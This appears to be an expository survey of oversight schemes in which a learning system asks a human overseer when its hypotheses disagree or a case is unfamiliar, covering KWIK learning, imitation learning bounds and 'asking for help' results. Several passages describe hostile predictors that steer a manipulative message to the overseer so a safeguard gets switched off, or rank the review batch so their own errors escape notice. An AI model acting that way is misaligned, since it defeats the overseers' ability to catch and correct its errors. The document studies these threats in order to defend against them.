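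It is hard to decide what counts as answering badly. If the overseer chooses between "Hello" and "Hi" at random, the predictor has a loss of 1 bit on the comparison, but so does the good predictor, and the program learns nothing from the label. The program needs to estimate the difference between the two losses, and Christiano sees no clear way to do this without access to the hypotheses. He would accept strong assumptions, such as that the good predictor can tell which questions the system will get wrong, but the solution still has to work when the errors are adversarial.

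He also describes a harder version in which one question leads to many others. A person estimating how many 100-bit primes there are might ask the system how many start with 0 and how many start with 1, then divide each group again. This produces one question for every string of up to 100 bits, or about $2.5\times10^{30}$ in total. The human would never see most of them, but an error in one can affect the answers above it and make the final estimate wrong. The bound for random choice is useless here because it is proportional to $N$. If the hypotheses could be listed and their disagreement reached the top question, a program could trace the disagreement down one level at a time without searching the whole tree. For an opaque predictor, Christiano thought this version was much harder to solve, or even to state well.

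### Questions that a bad hypothesis wants asked

Even with a list, asking the overseer about every case where hypotheses disagree gives each hypothesis some influence over what the overseer reads. Jessica Taylor raised this objection in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. A hostile predictor could agree with the good one everywhere except on one strange question that does damage when a human sees it. For the assistant's overseer, this might be a message meant to persuade its reader to switch off a safeguard. The program would show the overseer this message because the predictors disagree about it.

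Taylor proposes asking the human only about questions that arise naturally. The system answers each question before receiving the next. If the predictors that have scored well so far roughly agree, it gives their answer. If they differ significantly, it asks the human, gives the human's answer and uses it to update every predictor's score. A hostile predictor can still time its disagreement to send a particular question to the human, but asking a question that would have come up anyway is unlikely to be harmful.

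This also replaces bad answers with delays. If one of 1,024 definite hypotheses is right, the system would ask at most 1,023 questions and never give a wrong answer. But several of those questions could arrive on a day when the human has time for only one, or at a moment when waiting is dangerous. Taylor's partial solution is to predict which questions will come up and settle disagreements early. She wants this search to be weak, meaning that it shouldn't inspect the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of possibilities. If a program drafts 1,000 likely requests without consulting the predictors and then picks the one they disagree on most, they can influence the choice by at most $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. That is far too little to compose a persuasive message, although the predictors could still select one that was already among the drafts.

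A developer who uses query synthesis therefore has another reason, besides avoiding label noise, to keep constructed cases realistic. Christiano's synthesizer constructs the observations that are likely tomorrow. It goes further than Taylor's limited search because training rewards it for finding cases that the actor would handle badly.

### Knowing what it knows

Taylor's scheme is a type of KWIK learning, a term from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). On every question, the learner must either give an answer within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the correct one or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer. The number of "I don't knows" must stay below a fixed limit no matter how the questions are chosen.

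Arbital's *Reliable prediction* illustrates this with 100 experts who each give a probability. The learner answers when the probabilities from all the experts with good records are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Otherwise, it asks the human and updates the records. If the experts give definite answers and one is always right, the learner asks at most 99 times.

The learner can also handle linear rules, where the overseer's rating is an exact weighted sum of $d$ features with unknown weights. Each rating gives one equation for the weights. Once a new case's features are a linear combination of those in earlier cases, the learner can calculate its rating from theirs. It therefore outputs "I don't know" at most $d$ times. For the reward model with 4,096 features, that is at most 4,096 times, or about 41 days of labels. The learner would need more labels if the ratings were noisy.

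Researchers have proved that efficient KWIK learning is possible for few classes beyond small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. The requirement is hard to meet because the learner can't choose which cases it sees. Suppose the refund threshold could be any of 1,000 amounts, and customers ask for those amounts in increasing order. Each approval rules out only one threshold, so the learner may have to ask 999 times, whereas a binary search would need 10 questions.

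*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets a related aim called inductive ambiguity identification, which is to detect when past labels leave the right answer to a new case open. The paper illustrates this with a parable about a network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. A better system would detect that it had no examples of Soviet tanks under clouds and request a label for one. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank types and another about brightness would output "I don't know" for its first bright picture of an American tank.

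This works only if the learner has both hypotheses. If it has no hypothesis about tank types, it will classify the picture by its brightness without reporting any uncertainty. The usual guarantees require one hypothesis to be correct, an assumption known as *realizability*. Researchers have studied a version of KWIK without this assumption, but as Taylor and colleagues point out, the number of labels needed can then grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

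They also consider conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. That doesn't meet their aim, because even a single error could be highly undesirable. The 95% rate also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and the enemy could start disguising tanks after learning how the classifier works.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

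In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a guarantee for much richer hypotheses, including ones in which the overseer acts partly at random. Their imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models of the overseer, each with a prior weight. The list could be all computer programs of a certain kind. They assume that one of these models is exactly right. The environment never resets, so an early mistake can change everything that follows.

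At each step, the imitator does the following.

1. It ranks the models by their weight given the overseer's actions so far. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these top models gives it, and acts with that probability.
3. With the probability left over, it asks the overseer to act.

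Suppose one top model gives a 70% chance that the overseer makes an exception for a late refund and a 30% chance of a refusal, while another gives 90% and 10%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it, so it makes the exception 70% of the time, refuses 10% of the time and asks the overseer the remaining 20% of the time. A hostile model can therefore lower the probability of an action but can't raise it. As long as the true model is among the top ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the overseer would.

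Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays among the top ones forever with a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w$, and that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking has to shrink over time, but the bound is very large. With two actions, $w = 1/1{,}024$ and $\alpha = w/100$, the true model stays in the set with a probability of at least 99%, but the bound is about $5\times10^{19}$. Since $\alpha$ has to shrink along with $w$, the bound grows as the fourth power of $1/w$, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness.

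They also bound the probability of any bad event in terms of its probability if the overseer had acted throughout. With the same numbers and 1,000 steps, this bound is below 1 only for events that the overseer would cause with probability under about $10^{-160{,}000{,}000}$. The theorem shows that such a guarantee can exist, but the formula is no use for setting a labelling budget.

The imitator asked far fewer questions in a simulation. It had about half a million candidate models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The true model was among the candidates, and none of the others was adversarial.

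### How many questions a hostile model can force

Cohen announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and commenters discussed how many questions the program would have to ask. Christiano described a case with $N$ hypotheses and $N$ decisions. At one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the right hypothesis predicts a different one. At every other decision, a different bad hypothesis is the only one that doesn't predict the right action. Each time, one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest, and the program can't determine whether that hypothesis is right. It has to ask the human every time, so the number of questions must grow at least as fast as $1/w$. Christiano thought the prior weight of an exact model of a human was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

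Cohen agreed with the conclusion but found the case far-fetched, because most hypotheses would make ordinary errors early on and each answer would remove a large share of them. After that, the outcome would depend on how much weight the hostile hypotheses have compared with the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, turned this ratio into an algorithm for yes-or-no actions and hypotheses that give definite answers. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of at least $\delta$ and the hostile ones have a combined weight of at most $\varepsilon$. The program drops every hypothesis lighter than $\delta$. It acts if the remaining hypotheses are unanimous or if one side outweighs the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it asks. When it acts on such a majority, the hostile hypotheses can't have changed the result. While much more than $\varepsilon$ of the weight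 remains, the program asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half. After that, at most about $\varepsilon/\delta$ hypotheses are left and each answer removes at least one. The total is roughly

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 1/1{,}024$, that is about 17 questions. The algorithm avoids the 1,023 questions of the earlier example by allowing honest mistakes. If each of 1,024 non-hostile hypotheses has its own exception, the majority wins every vote, and the program gets the true exception wrong without asking. Kosoy assumes that a predictor made up only of non-hostile hypotheses would be safe.

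Christiano accepted that this settles the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and overseers who don't act at random. He still thought that $\varepsilon/\delta$ might be $2^{100}$ or more. If a full description of the overseer takes a trillion bits, a hostile model could easily be 100 bits shorter than the true one, and each bit saved doubles its weight. Cohen expected the hostile model to be longer, because it has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. They did not resolve this disagreement, which matters more to the result than any detail of the algorithm.

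Christiano's other objection was that an efficient neural network probably runs only its best hypothesis most of the time, and running all the rival hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by $\varepsilon/\delta$.

Some researchers doubt that hostile models are a serious danger in this setting. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that a system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016. Even if they are right, an imitator could make smaller errors that its developer would want to catch.

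### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior weights with a measure of similarity. At each step, the agent acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

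Plaut and colleagues proved that, without further restrictions, any agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of cases has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. Their construction divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of its decisions there. If each wrong action has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing catastrophe, the agent's chance of surviving about 450,000 wrong actions is around 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

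The positive result needs two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, such as one with a finite Littlestone dimension. Second, what the mentor did in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. Write $\mu(x,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in case $x$, and $\pi(x)$ for the mentor's action there. For some constant $L$,

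$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, which it trains by asking the mentor at random moments. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar case, and asks the mentor if not. The random questions limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the similarity check limits how much harm each mistake does. A hostile policy can only get the agent to take actions that the mentor took in nearly the same situation.

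Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. Both the shortfall per step compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks tend to zero. Earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, which would let the agent eventually ask about each one. For avoiding catastrophe alone, the new bound on the share of steps with a question, over $T$ steps with cases described by $n$ numbers, is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out the constants gives these values:

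| Numbers describing a case | Share of a million decisions with a question | Decisions needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

At 100,000 decisions a day, reaching the first row's $10^8$ decisions takes about three years. Reward models describe a case by thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is of little use for them unless a much shorter description captures everything relevant to safety. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and declines to act on unfamiliar inputs. Its bound also gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows.

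### When the predictor also picks the cases

All these guarantees assume that a fixed program, which the predictor can't influence, decides when to ask the overseer. The program compares weights on a list or measures a distance. If the assistant is a single large network, the easiest place for the developer to get those weights and distances is the network itself. The network may represent a stranger's request for a customer's bank details almost exactly like the customer's own request. The distance would then be small, so the assistant would answer without asking. If the network also ranks the day's log for the overseer, the same error keeps the answer out of the batch the overseer reviews. A hostile network could do this on purpose and fill the batch with answers it predicts the overseer will approve.

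A second network can rank the cases, but this helps only with errors that it doesn't share with the predictor. An independent random draw doesn't depend on any network's output. If the developer draws cases after the predictor has answered, as in counterfactual oversight, the predictor can't lower a case's chance of selection or choose which questions the overseer sees, but it still writes the answers that the overseer reads.

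Random sampling can still miss a rare error for a long time, and similarity checks may not catch it sooner if the case looks familiar. If one such error would be catastrophic, the developer needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising the case, such as requiring a person to approve every irreversible action of a certain kind, whatever the predictor's confidence. Requiring approval for every disclosure of bank details is practical if the assistant has reason to make only a few a day, but those approvals use some of the same 100 labels.
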